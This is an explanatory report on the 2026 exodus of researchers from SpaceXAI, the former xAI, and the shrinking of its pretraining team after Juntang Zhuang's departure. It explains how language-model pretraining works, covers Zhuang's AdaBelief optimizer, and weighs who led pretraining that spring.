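# The depletion of SpaceXAI's pretraining team and the exit of Juntang Zhuang

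## From xAI to SpaceXAI: the company and its Grok models before the exits

In May 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left Elon Musk's AI lab since his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February. According to accounts of that report, the core pretraining team had shrunk to a handful of people after its lead, Juntang Zhuang, left. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model.

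Musk and 11 researchers founded the lab as xAI in March 2023. Its chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, had come from Google DeepMind. Musk promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. xAI built Grok, a chatbot and the family of language models behind it. The first version reached a small group of users in November 2023, after about two months of training. Most people first used Grok on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022.

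In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. The deal gave xAI a channel for its chatbot and a stream of new text to train on. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in preparation for selling shares to the public, reports about 350 million posts a day on X. That count includes reposts and exchanges with Grok, so the amount of new human writing must be much smaller.

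### The data centers

xAI's other large asset was computing power. Its first big data center, Colossus, occupies a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and a second complex, Colossus II, spreads across Memphis and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi. Together they supply about one gigawatt of compute, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX put the time needed to bring the first cluster of chips online at 122 days for Colossus and 91 days for Colossus II, against an industry norm of about two years for a 100-megawatt site. The comparison flatters the company somewhat, because the two-year figure is for building on empty land and xAI refitted existing industrial buildings. Even so, few labs had assembled so much hardware so quickly.

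SpaceX's AI segment, which combines Grok, X and the data centers, took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It also had capital spending of $12.7 billion that year and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

The spending reflected a view, which SpaceX shared with investors, that the key constraints on AI progress were physical: chip manufacturing, data centers and power generation. If that is right, a lab with a gigawatt of compute can lose some researchers without serious harm. But in the same filing, the company also listed the ability to "attract and retain highly skilled technical talent" among the barriers to entering the AI business. How much the 2026 departures mattered depends largely on whether physical constraints or talent limited Grok more.

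### The merger and the new management

SpaceX's all-stock purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026. Holders of xAI received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each of their own, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The terms valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, figures that Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes to people familiar with the matter. Musk controlled both companies, so independent parties did not negotiate these prices, and the $250 billion is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. The exchange gave xAI's shareholders stock in a company that was preparing for a public share sale, which it held in June.

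Musk's stated reason for the purchase was to put data centers in orbit, where solar power is nearly constant. SpaceX did not expect to launch its first computing satellites before 2028, so the Grok models of 2026 would have to be trained at data centers in Memphis and Southaven.

Musk reorganized the lab within days. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that on 11 February he told staff the lab would work in four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. Musk wrote on X that the change was meant to "improve speed of execution" and had required "parting ways with some people". *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports this post alongside the departure that week of co-founder Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety.

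Babu and Hu reported for Reuters that each area had its own head, with Aman Madaan leading Grok's main model and voice, Manuel Kroiss leading coding models and machine-learning infrastructure, Guodong Zhang leading Imagine, and Toby Pohlen leading Macrohard. Pretraining did not appear as a separate area. It presumably fell mostly under Madaan's main-model group, with support from Kroiss's infrastructure engineers, but the public descriptions of the new structure were organized by product and don't make clear where the pretraining team belonged.

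In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from its foundations. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected his statement with the loss of about a dozen senior engineers and a reported pause in the Macrohard project. Pohlen had left only weeks after taking charge of that project. By early May, every co-founder except Musk had gone (Wayt, 2026, *SpaceX and xAI*). They included Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen, so three of the four people who took over the February teams were out within three months.

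In April SpaceX put Michael Nicolls, the senior vice president who oversaw its Starlink satellite internet service, in charge of the lab as president. He announced a further overhaul of the engineering team. He told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The lab's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, left the same month. SpaceX also agreed in April to work with Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that it later bought.

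Less than two months after the memo, SpaceX described Grok in a filing for prospective shareholders as "one of the world's most advanced frontier models". It cited Grok's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, on which Grok had reached the level of the leading models within two years of its first release. That claim concerns 2025. The memo is better evidence of the lab's standing in the spring of 2026, because Nicolls was writing to his own engineers, while SpaceX was trying to sell stock.

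### A lab with three names

News coverage from 2026 uses several names for the same organization. It was founded as xAI, and after the purchase of X in 2025 its parent company was legally named X.AI Holdings. In May 2026, Musk said that he was ending xAI as a separate company and that Grok and X would together become SpaceX's AI division, called SpaceXAI. The formal rebranding did not happen until July.

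For a while, people used both the old and new names. The Information put "SpaceXAI" in the headline of its report on the exits and wrote of "xAI's Grok models" in the second sentence. SpaceX still used "xAI" throughout its 1 June filing.

The lab took its third name, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), in October 2026. President Trump had directed federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and Musk agreed to an X user's suggestion that the lab do the same. Its website and legal terms changed to match within the month. This report calls the lab xAI before the merger and SpaceXAI from then on.

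### How a language model comes about

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. The biggest models have trillions of them.

Pretraining gives the parameters useful values. Engineers collect a huge dataset of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. As the model works through the data, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. After trillions of such predictions, the model has picked up grammar, many facts, several programming languages and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict the next token. A pretraining team's job is to handle the practical difficulties of doing this on tens of thousands of chips at once.

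This stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but rather poor at being helpful. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training is the later stages of training, which turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. Engineers usually start by training the model on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more frequent. The grader can be a set of automatic tests for a programming task, and it may be a person or another model for a conversation. Some of this work needs a lot of human labor. The people who labeled and wrote data for Grok were xAI's largest division until September 2025, when the company laid off 500 of them.

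A lab can post-train one base model several times and release each result under a new version number, so a new Grok is not necessarily a new base model. Damage to a pretraining team may therefore take a while to show. The lab can keep improving its existing base model, and the loss becomes visible, if at all, when it is time to train the next one.

### What the specialized groups made

Other groups built systems for narrower uses than the main Grok model. In August 2025 the coding group released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap model for coding agents, which write and edit software. Its Grok Build, available by May 2026, runs up to eight such agents at once from a programmer's command line. Babu and Hu noted that executives had called coding a priority in February.

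The voice group made Grok Voice, which lets people talk with Grok in real time. Businesses can use the same technology to build telephone or customer-service agents that recognize speech in several languages and look up information during the call. SpaceX wrote that the lab developed it in under six months.

A world model predicts how a scene or environment will change, often in response to the actions of a user or robot inside the simulation. An ordinary video generator such as Imagine, which made clips of up to 15 seconds from a prompt, produces video that viewers can only watch. Video games are one obvious application of world models. In October 2025 Musk had announced an xAI game studio and a plan to release an AI-generated game before the end of 2026.

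### Grok releases up to April 2026

By the time of its share sale SpaceX counted four major versions of Grok, along with a number of variants. The main text models were these:

| Model | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | First preview, for selected users of X; xAI published the parameters in March 2024 |
| Grok-1.5 | May 2024 | Better reasoning; could take in 128,000 tokens at once |
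| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Stronger general performance; image generation through an outside company's model |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Trained at Colossus with, by Musk's account, ten times the compute of Grok-2; added a reasoning mode |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | New flagship, with a costlier "Heavy" version |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Performance close to Grok 4 with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens |
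| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Incremental update to reasoning and conversational style |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | Latest version at the time of SpaceX's June filing |

The intervals between whole-number Grok releases shortened at first. Grok-2 came nine months after Grok-1, Grok 3 came six months after Grok-2, and Grok 4 came less than five months after Grok 3. When SpaceX bought the lab, nearly seven months had passed since Grok 4 without a Grok 5, longer than either of the two previous intervals, and the wait continued through the spring. This is only limited evidence of a slowdown, because version numbers are partly a marketing choice and larger models take longer to train. But the delay began before the merger, so the departures that followed the merger cannot fully explain it.

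On 1 June 2026, some weeks after the news of the exits, SpaceX reported that Grok-5 was in training at Colossus II. The company expected its next generation of models to grow toward "multiple trillions of parameters".

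## What a pretraining team does and where a small one breaks down

The main training run is too expensive to repeat, so a pretraining team makes most of its important decisions before the run begins. The number of people a lab needs therefore depends on whether it has finished designing its next model. Grok-5 was in training by 1 June, so at least one large run had passed the design stage within weeks of the reported exits.

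Frontier labs publish little about how they pretrain their models, but developers of open models publish much more. Three detailed accounts date from 2026: Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*; *K2-Horizon*, from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence; and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues. The largest models they describe have between 375 and 501 billion parameters, well short of the "multiple trillions" that SpaceX had in mind for Grok.

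### Collecting and filtering data

Reflection started with 245 billion web pages. Its engineers wrote their own software to extract the text, because common open-source tools often garble or drop mathematics and code. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents.

Next the team had to decide which pages to discard. The usual filters for web text keep pages that resemble ordinary prose, which technical pages often don't. Reflection tested these filters on the technical web data it had chosen to keep and found they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens, equal to 13% of all the unique text in its final mixture. Instead, it sorted pages by subject and built separate filters for each subject.

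The engineers also had to decide how often to repeat each kind of text. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were unique. It trained on the average piece of code more than twice and never trained on some of the non-English web text.

A mistake in the data mixture triggers no warning. The model trains normally, and the damage appears weeks later, for example as poor performance in mathematics, after the lab has already used the compute. This makes data one of the worst areas in which to lose experienced people.

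A lab can buy some of this work. Arcee, a small American company, got all the pretraining data for its Trinity Large model from DatologyAI, a data-curation firm, including more than 8 trillion tokens of AI-generated text. The arrangement still needed coordination. Sirovatka and colleagues built the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, before the multilingual data was ready. They say this is why it handles Chinese, Japanese and Korean relatively inefficiently.

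### Choosing the architecture

All three teams chose a mixture-of-experts design for their largest model. In this design, a router sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token. The number of these active parameters largely determines how much compute training takes.

Routers tend to overload some experts and underuse others. A common remedy shifts the router toward underused experts by a fixed amount after every step. Arcee's first attempts at Trinity Large were unstable, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that the fixed amount was one cause, because corrections that never shrink keep overshooting. They made each correction smaller as the load came into balance. Reflection had similar trouble late in training and gradually reduced the corrections to zero over the run. Either fix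 takes only a few lines of code, but it is hard to recognize the balancing rule as a likely cause when a run goes wrong, and a team that has lost its specialists may spend weeks looking elsewhere.

Hardware also limits the choice of architecture. Reflection had to shrink one of Beam's basic building blocks after finding an error in the software that ran it on Nvidia's newest chips. Its engineers checked that the smaller version lost no quality before adopting it.

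### Small trial runs and scaling laws

Teams test their ideas on small models and extrapolate. Reflection trained a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Within each comparison, every model got the same number of tokens per active parameter. The team then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a larger model will do:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and C is the compute used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls toward a floor, c, as compute grows.

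For each proposed change, the engineers calculated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. If it would have needed 10% more, the change had a compute efficiency of 1.1. They treated differences of up to 5% as noise and accepted a change only if it helped reliably at several sizes without making training less stable. The final model performed as they had predicted from the ladder.

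The method has weak points that a newcomer might not know about. Reflection got almost no useful signal from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. Small trials also use so little text that they may never repeat a document, while the full run repeats much of its data. A small dataset of excellent text can therefore look better in trials than it does in the full run. The engineers corrected for this by shrinking the available data in proportion to each trial.

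### Estimating compute and time

A standard estimate of the compute for a run is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Applying one parameter to one token takes a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, which makes six. The estimate leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to each other, but for Beam that part was only about 2% of the total.

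Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. On 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run would take just over ten days at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of peak speed that goes into useful work is called utilization. The run takes about 26 days at 40% utilization and 52 days at 20%.

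The formula is fairly accurate for a real run. It gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Beam, which would take Reflection's 6,144 chips between 15 and 16 days at the average utilization of 18%. The run took 21.9 days, about 17 of which produced lasting progress.

### Setting the optimizer and learning rate

The optimizer is the algorithm that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters, and Zhuang's research was in this area. The learning rate sets the size of these changes. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the lab wastes compute on slow progress.

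The best learning rate changes with the size of the model, so engineers can't just copy it from a trial run. The K2 team found that it fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters, so a model with four times as many needs about half the learning rate. Reflection used a more elaborate formula that also included the number of tokens and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. The company took some of the exponents from published research and measured the others.

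Even with formulas, a pretraining team has to use judgment. For its 375-billion-parameter model, the K2 team first planned a batch of 67 million tokens, close to what the Chinese lab DeepSeek had used for a similar amount of training. In small trials at three model widths, halving the batch cut the final training loss by about 3–5%. On text the models had not seen, the gain was 1.1% at one width and 0.4% at another, and at the third the smaller batch did very slightly worse. The team halved the batch, but other engineers could reasonably have kept the original plan.

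### Spreading the work over thousands of chips

No single chip can hold a model of this size, so engineers divide the model among the chips in a group and divide each batch among the groups. Each way of dividing the work saves memory but requires more communication. The K2 team split individual layers only among the eight chips inside one server, because connections between servers were too slow for the constant communication this involves.

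Small inefficiencies waste a lot of computing time at this scale. At Reflection, a routine that rescales numbers between layers took up so much of each chip that it delayed messages to other chips. Replacing it with another version cut the time per training step by 10%.

Other problems appear only at full scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup Inc., 2026) describes the pretraining of a 102-billion-parameter model on a Korean cluster with 504 chips. A storage bottleneck appeared when the job ran on 60 servers, but not in tests on two to four. Staff from five organizations worked to find the cause. A team of a few people can run the small tests but may have nobody who understands the storage system.

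Utilization varies widely between projects. *Neurograf v1* (2026), an account of a Romanian family of language models, reports about 50% for its mid-sized models on just four chips, where communication is easy. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% for ByteDance's MegaScale system on 12,288 chips, so utilization can also be high at large scale. Reflection reached only 21% once a run was at steady speed. Some of the difference is probably because mixture-of-experts models require more communication for each useful calculation and newer chips are harder to use fully.

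xAI's utilization was about 11%, according to a person who had seen an internal memo and spoke to The Information. The company then had around 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival lab said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to pass 40%, but considered 11% appallingly low. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives figures of up to 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. At 11%, the hypothetical run above would take 95 days.

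The 11% figure is weaker evidence about Grok's pretraining than it might seem, because it appears to be an average over all of xAI's chips. Research teams use chips in bursts, with quiet periods while they study results, so a single large run may have had a considerably higher figure. The hardware could also be part of the cause. Tom's Hardware points to the mixture of chip architectures in the first Colossus, which more engineers could not have changed.

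Even so, the figure bears on whether hardware or talent limited Grok more. Raising utilization from 11% to 22% would have given xAI as much useful compute as doubling its number of chips, and such improvements depend mostly on skilled infrastructure engineers. Musk evidently came to see waste as a problem of staff behavior too. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that in November Musk warned engineers they could be fired for wasting chips.

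### Watching for hardware faults and loss spikes

Once the run begins, the team has to keep it going. While training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes.

The software can usually restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. But a restart loses more time than the few minutes of downtime. Beam's run had 103 recoveries. In the median recovery, the run took about ten minutes to complete its first new step and then another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. The run crashed again 19 times before it had fully recovered from the previous crash.

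Reflection's engineers collected fixes during the run and installed them together before the last fifth of it. They adjusted the alarms, changed how often the software saved checkpoints, and improved the detection of faulty hardware. The share of time that produced lasting progress rose from 73% to 92%. A team that could barely keep up with restarting the job would have struggled to make these improvements as well.

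Chips that slow down can be harder to deal with than chips that fail. All the chips have to finish a step before the next one starts, so a single slow server delays the whole run, often without producing an error message. At the Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. The operators had no tool for measuring the speed of each step and noticed slow servers only by comparing one session with another.

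Training can also fail through loss spikes, in which the model's predictions suddenly get much worse even though the hardware may be working normally. Many spikes pass within a few steps, but when one persists, engineers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and discard the training since. The K2 team did this 40 times with its largest model. The longest rollback erased 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

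Late in the first half of that run, automatic recovery was not enough to fix a loss spike. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed there. The run got past that point only after an engineer rolled it back further, to step 196,000. A similar problem soon followed near step 200,520, and the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 solved it.

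The team deliberately put no limit on these repeated restarts. It treated them as a sign that an engineer should look at the checkpoint and decide how far back to go. If no suitable engineer is available, thousands of chips can replay the same few minutes of training for days.

Good design can reduce the need for such rescues. Trinity Large trained on all 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, after Sirovatka and colleagues dealt with instability in the early attempts. They prioritized stability partly because they lacked the time and compute to recover from a bad run. But this was one run of one model, and a much larger Grok could have problems they never encountered.

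### Handing over the base model

A pretraining team also has to decide how to end the run. The K2 team kept the learning rate at its peak until the last step, then averaged the parameters from four late checkpoints, which had an effect similar to lowering the learning rate gradually. It then continued training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, which also raised the amount of text the model could take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000.

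The people who do post-training need to know what data the model has already been trained on. K2's developers added examples of AI agents at work before post-training began, so its scores at that stage were not comparable with those of ordinary base models. An engineer who didn't know this could mistake the effect of the added data for a stronger base model and plan the next run on that assumption.

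### What stays in the code and what leaves with people

When a pretraining team leaves, the company keeps the training software, datasets, fitted scaling laws, settings, logs and checkpoints. K2's developers published 380 checkpoints for their six models, along with their data, logs and code, enough for outsiders to retrace much of the work.

Much of the general expertise is also public. Sirovatka and colleagues modified TorchTitan, an open-source training framework, and followed published DeepSeek designs for many parts of their model. xAI could use the same material no matter who left.

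Records preserve the reasons for a choice less well. For example, one of the K2 loss monitor's conditions for a restart was that the loss stay above 0.97 for ten steps in a row. That was abnormal toward the end of the first phase of training, when the loss averaged about 0.88. After the team changed the data, the normal loss was about 0.98 or higher. The 0.97 threshold is still in the code, but a new engineer has to realize that it suits only one mixture of data.

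Knowledge of failed experiments can also be lost when the people who ran them leave. Arcee tested a tokenizer that represented English text with about 29% fewer tokens, which would have made the model cheaper to run. It dropped the idea because it could not get the improvement in model quality that earlier research had led it to expect, and it recorded this. In a lab without such a record, the next team might see the 29% figure and repeat the experiment.

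xAI would lose the most when departing employees had worked closely with its own unusual systems. An experienced hire from another lab would already understand scaling laws and learning rates, but would need time to learn which of xAI's alarms matter, which servers are unreliable and why earlier Grok runs went wrong.

### How many people a run needs

*K2-Horizon* lists 13 core contributors for pretraining methods and infrastructure and 11 for pretraining data. One person is on both lists, so the core group had 23 members. Seven others helped. Together they pretrained six models, and many also worked on later stages.

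The Trinity report lists 23 authors for everything from the tokenizer to post-training. Seven worked for Prime Intellect, which managed the chips, and the other 16 for Arcee. That count doesn't include DatologyAI's data team. So a few dozen people can pretrain a good model of 400 billion parameters, provided that some of them work for outside suppliers.

By the 6ND formula, K2's largest model took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations and Trinity Large about 1.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly an eighth and a fourteenth as many as the hypothetical example. Staff need not grow in proportion to compute, but larger runs have more hardware failures and leave less room for expensive mistakes.

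A "handful" is far fewer people than either open-model team had. The comparison is rough, however, because The Information was describing xAI's core pretraining team, and employees elsewhere in the company may have handled much of the data and infrastructure work. The open-model teams' headcounts include the people who did that work.

A handful of experts could plausibly be enough for a run with a finished design, because software already handles most interruptions. ByteRobust kept training productive 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 chips, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. At the Korean cluster, automatic retries got the job running again in a third of cases, compared with an eighth for manual recovery, and reduced the median downtime from 3.3 hours to 1.9. This comparison covers only 12 series of automatic retries, and the engineers may well have handled the harder failures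 by hand.

AI agents strengthen the case for a small team. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes agents that run training experiments in rounds and keep the best version found. When the experiment software breaks, they use the error logs to diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which then goes through normal code review and testing. With such tools, a few strong engineers could supervise work that used to require a much larger team, as long as they know enough to reject a plausible but wrong repair.

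This works best when the lab is repeating a known recipe with mature software on familiar chips. SpaceXAI was planning much larger models, and it also began rewriting its training software, which would make some of its old logs and habits less useful. A few remaining experts could plausibly have finished an existing run. They would have had a much harder time if they also had to choose the data, run the trials and settle the design for the next model.

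## Juntang Zhuang's work and the leadership of Grok pretraining

Juntang Zhuang joined xAI by the summer of 2024, so he probably knew things about earlier Grok training runs that an outside replacement would have to learn. It is less clear how much of the pretraining work he directed in 2026, because journalists named three different people as its leader that spring.

### From medical imaging to Grok

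Zhuang did his early research at Yale University under James Duncan, who co-wrote 14 of the 16 papers listed on Zhuang's website. In several of the earliest, from 2018 and 2019, Zhuang used brain scans to study autism or to predict how patients would respond to treatment. Around 2020 he turned to the mathematics of training neural networks, working on optimizers and on ways to calculate changes to a model's parameters accurately with less memory.

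He later worked at OpenAI. By his own account, he was a core contributor to GPT-4o, a primary contributor to the image generator DALL·E 3, and the first contributor to OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. He also says he alone invented GPT-4 Turbo's long-context algorithm, which is for handling very long inputs. OpenAI has published little about how it built these systems, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the work was his.

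Zhuang describes himself as the pretraining lead for Grok-2 mini, a smaller version of Grok-2, and as a core contributor to Grok-2. Grok-2 mini is the only model whose pretraining he publicly says he led. Grok-2 came out in August 2024, so he must have joined xAI before then. His website lists no later Grok model, although xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025. He may have worked on those models and not updated the site.

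### How AdaBelief works

Zhuang's best-known paper, *AdaBelief Optimizer* (Zhuang, Tang et al., 2020), appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It proposed a small change to Adam, a very widely used optimizer. Jimmy Ba, later a co-founder of xAI, had introduced Adam with Diederik Kingma in 2014.

For each parameter, the training software calculates a gradient, g, which measures how the loss would change if the parameter rose slightly. The optimizer then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from only one batch of data, so Adam and AdaBelief keep a running average, m, of recent gradients. With the usual settings, the new m is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest gradient.

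The two optimizers differ in what they divide m by:

Adam: step = α × m / √v, where v is a running average of g²

AdaBelief: step = α × m / √s, where s is a running average of (g − m)²

Here α is the learning rate, 0.001 by default. The formulas leave out a correction for the averages starting at zero, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

v reflects how large the gradients have been, while s reflects how far they have been from their average, m. Zhuang and colleagues treat m as a prediction of the next gradient. If the gradients keep matching the prediction, the optimizer "believes" them and takes a long step; otherwise it takes a short one.

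Suppose that two parameters both have gradients that average 1. The first parameter's gradients alternate between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second's between −2 and 4. Once m has settled at about 1 for both, the steps are roughly as follows:

| | Steady gradient | Noisy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.9 and 1.1 | −2 and 4 |
| Adam's divisor, √v | 1.005 | 3.16 |
| Adam's step | 0.0010 | 0.00032 |
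| AdaBelief's divisor, √s | 0.1 | 3 |
| AdaBelief's step | 0.010 | 0.00033 |

Adam already moves the noisy parameter about a third as far as the steady one. With AdaBelief, the ratio falls to a thirtieth, almost entirely because the steady parameter moves farther.

The argument for this behavior is that a gradient that hardly changes indicates an even slope, where a long step is fairly safe. Adam's steps are too short on a steep but even slope because it shortens them based on the steepness itself.

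AdaBelief's advantage in such examples could come partly from taking longer steps in general. On average s can't be larger than v, so at the same learning rate AdaBelief tends to step at least as far as Adam. Zhuang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every optimizer in their simple demonstrations, and Adam might have done better with a higher one. But a higher rate would not make the two optimizers equivalent. In the example above, raising Adam's rate tenfold would match AdaBelief's step on the steady parameter but would also make the noisy parameter's step ten times as long.

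If a gradient never changed, s would shrink toward zero and the step would grow without limit. To prevent this, AdaBelief adds the constant ε to s at every update. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the corrected s can't fall below 10⁻⁵, which still allows steps about 300 times as long as Adam's.

The choice of ε can therefore matter a good deal. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, describes AdaBelief as usable with Adam's default settings. Those settings worked in many of the original experiments, but for image generators Zhuang and colleagues reduced ε to 10⁻¹² in one case and 10⁻¹⁶ in another.

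### The results of 2020

At the time, many researchers chose between Adam, which trained models quickly, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older method that uses one learning rate for all parameters. SGD was often slower, but models trained with it did better on images outside the training data. AdaBelief was meant to combine Adam's speed with SGD's performance on new images, and to stay stable when training was difficult.

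On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a small image classifier reached 70.08% accuracy when trained with AdaBelief, compared with 70.23% with SGD and 67.93% with AdamW, a refinement of Adam. This was a good result for AdaBelief, although the comparison was not fully controlled. Zhuang and colleagues could not search extensively for the best settings, so they ran AdaBelief with its defaults and used the best published results for the other optimizers.

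They also trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to generate images that fool a second network, which is trained to tell them from real pictures. This training often fails. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, AdaBelief averaged 83.0 with one early design and Adam averaged 96.6. With a more advanced design, the scores were much closer, at 12.52 and 13.05.

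The paper had less evidence on language. AdaBelief gave the best predictions with two of three sizes of LSTM, an older type of network, on a small collection of text. The paper's one translation test used a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. AdaBelief scored 35.85, slightly ahead of Adam (35.60) and slightly behind another optimizer, AdaHessian (35.90). A quarter-point lead over Adam on one small task is weak evidence about whether AdaBelief would help train a model like Grok.

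### How claimed speedups hold up

Independent tests of new optimizers have often been less favorable than the papers that introduced them. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared 15 popular optimizers, including AdaBelief, on eight training problems. The comparison covered four learning-rate schedules and four levels of tuning, with more than 50,000 runs. The rankings changed from problem to problem, and none of the newer methods consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one.

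Those problems were small, and the longest took about five and a half hours on a single chip. A later comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), came closer to the work of a pretraining team. It tested AdamW against ten alternatives on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The paper did not test AdaBelief, so its results are only indirect evidence about that optimizer.

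Many developers of new optimizers had claimed a 2× speedup over AdamW, meaning that they reached the same loss with half the training. Wen and colleagues suspected that the AdamW runs in these comparisons were poorly tuned. When they took an AdamW recipe that several of the earlier papers had used and changed only the learning rate, AdamW trained a model with about 100 million parameters up to twice as fast.

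They then tuned every optimizer separately. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted one setting at a time until no further change helped, then used the pattern in those results to choose settings for the largest model. Separate tuning matters because even similar optimizers can need very different settings. For example, the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls parameters toward zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

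Against this stronger baseline, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. The fastest ones treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them jointly, but their speedup fell to about 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Optimizers that adjust each parameter separately had an average speedup of less than 1.2×. AdaBelief also adjusts each parameter separately, so a large speedup from it in language-model pretraining would be surprising.

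The ranking of the best optimizers is less certain. A concurrent study found that two optimizers that adjust each parameter separately beat Muon, a leading matrix-based method. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to the other team's much smaller batches, which make gradients noisier and favor methods that smooth them. Wen and colleagues also tested no models close to frontier size. At least one large developer, the maker of Kimi K2, thought a new optimizer was worth using and trained the model with a version of Muon.

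A 1.1× speedup would still be useful, since it would shorten a 26-day training run by a little over two days. But xAI's utilization was low, so it could easily have gained more from better infrastructure than from a new optimizer. AdaBelief is also free for anyone to use, and Zhuang lists versions for several major software libraries, so SpaceXAI could not lose access to it when he left. His experience in tuning optimizers and diagnosing unstable training would be harder to replace.

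### Who led pretraining in 2026

Manuel Kroiss, an xAI co-founder, led the pretraining team until he told people in March 2026 that he was leaving, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Business Insider instead described him as the leader of Grok Code. He could have done both jobs, because the February reorganization put him in charge of coding models and the machine-learning infrastructure that pretraining depends on. Neither outlet said when he took over pretraining.

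In a memo to staff in April, Michael Nicolls, the lab's new president, named Devendra Chaplot to lead pretraining, with immediate effect. This suggests that Chaplot, rather than Zhuang, succeeded Kroiss. Chaplot had joined the month before. New India Abroad described him as a member of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a rival AI company, who had earlier done research at Mistral AI and Facebook. Kanchwala (2026), in *3 Indian-Origin Engineers Get Top Leadership Roles At Elon Musk’s xAI*, also reported his appointment on 9 April.

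News of the exits came in May. Briefs, a newsletter summarizing The Information's report, called Zhuang the lead of the pretraining team and wrote that the team had been hit especially hard after he left.

These accounts can plausibly be reconciled in at least two ways. Zhuang may have run the team day to day under Kroiss, or briefly after him, and left before Nicolls appointed Chaplot. Or Chaplot may have taken overall charge in April while Zhuang continued to lead a core group under him. Zhuang may also have replaced Chaplot within weeks, since management changed so often that spring, but no direct evidence supports this. The memo is the best evidence of who was formally in charge in early April, but it doesn't show who made the technical decisions.

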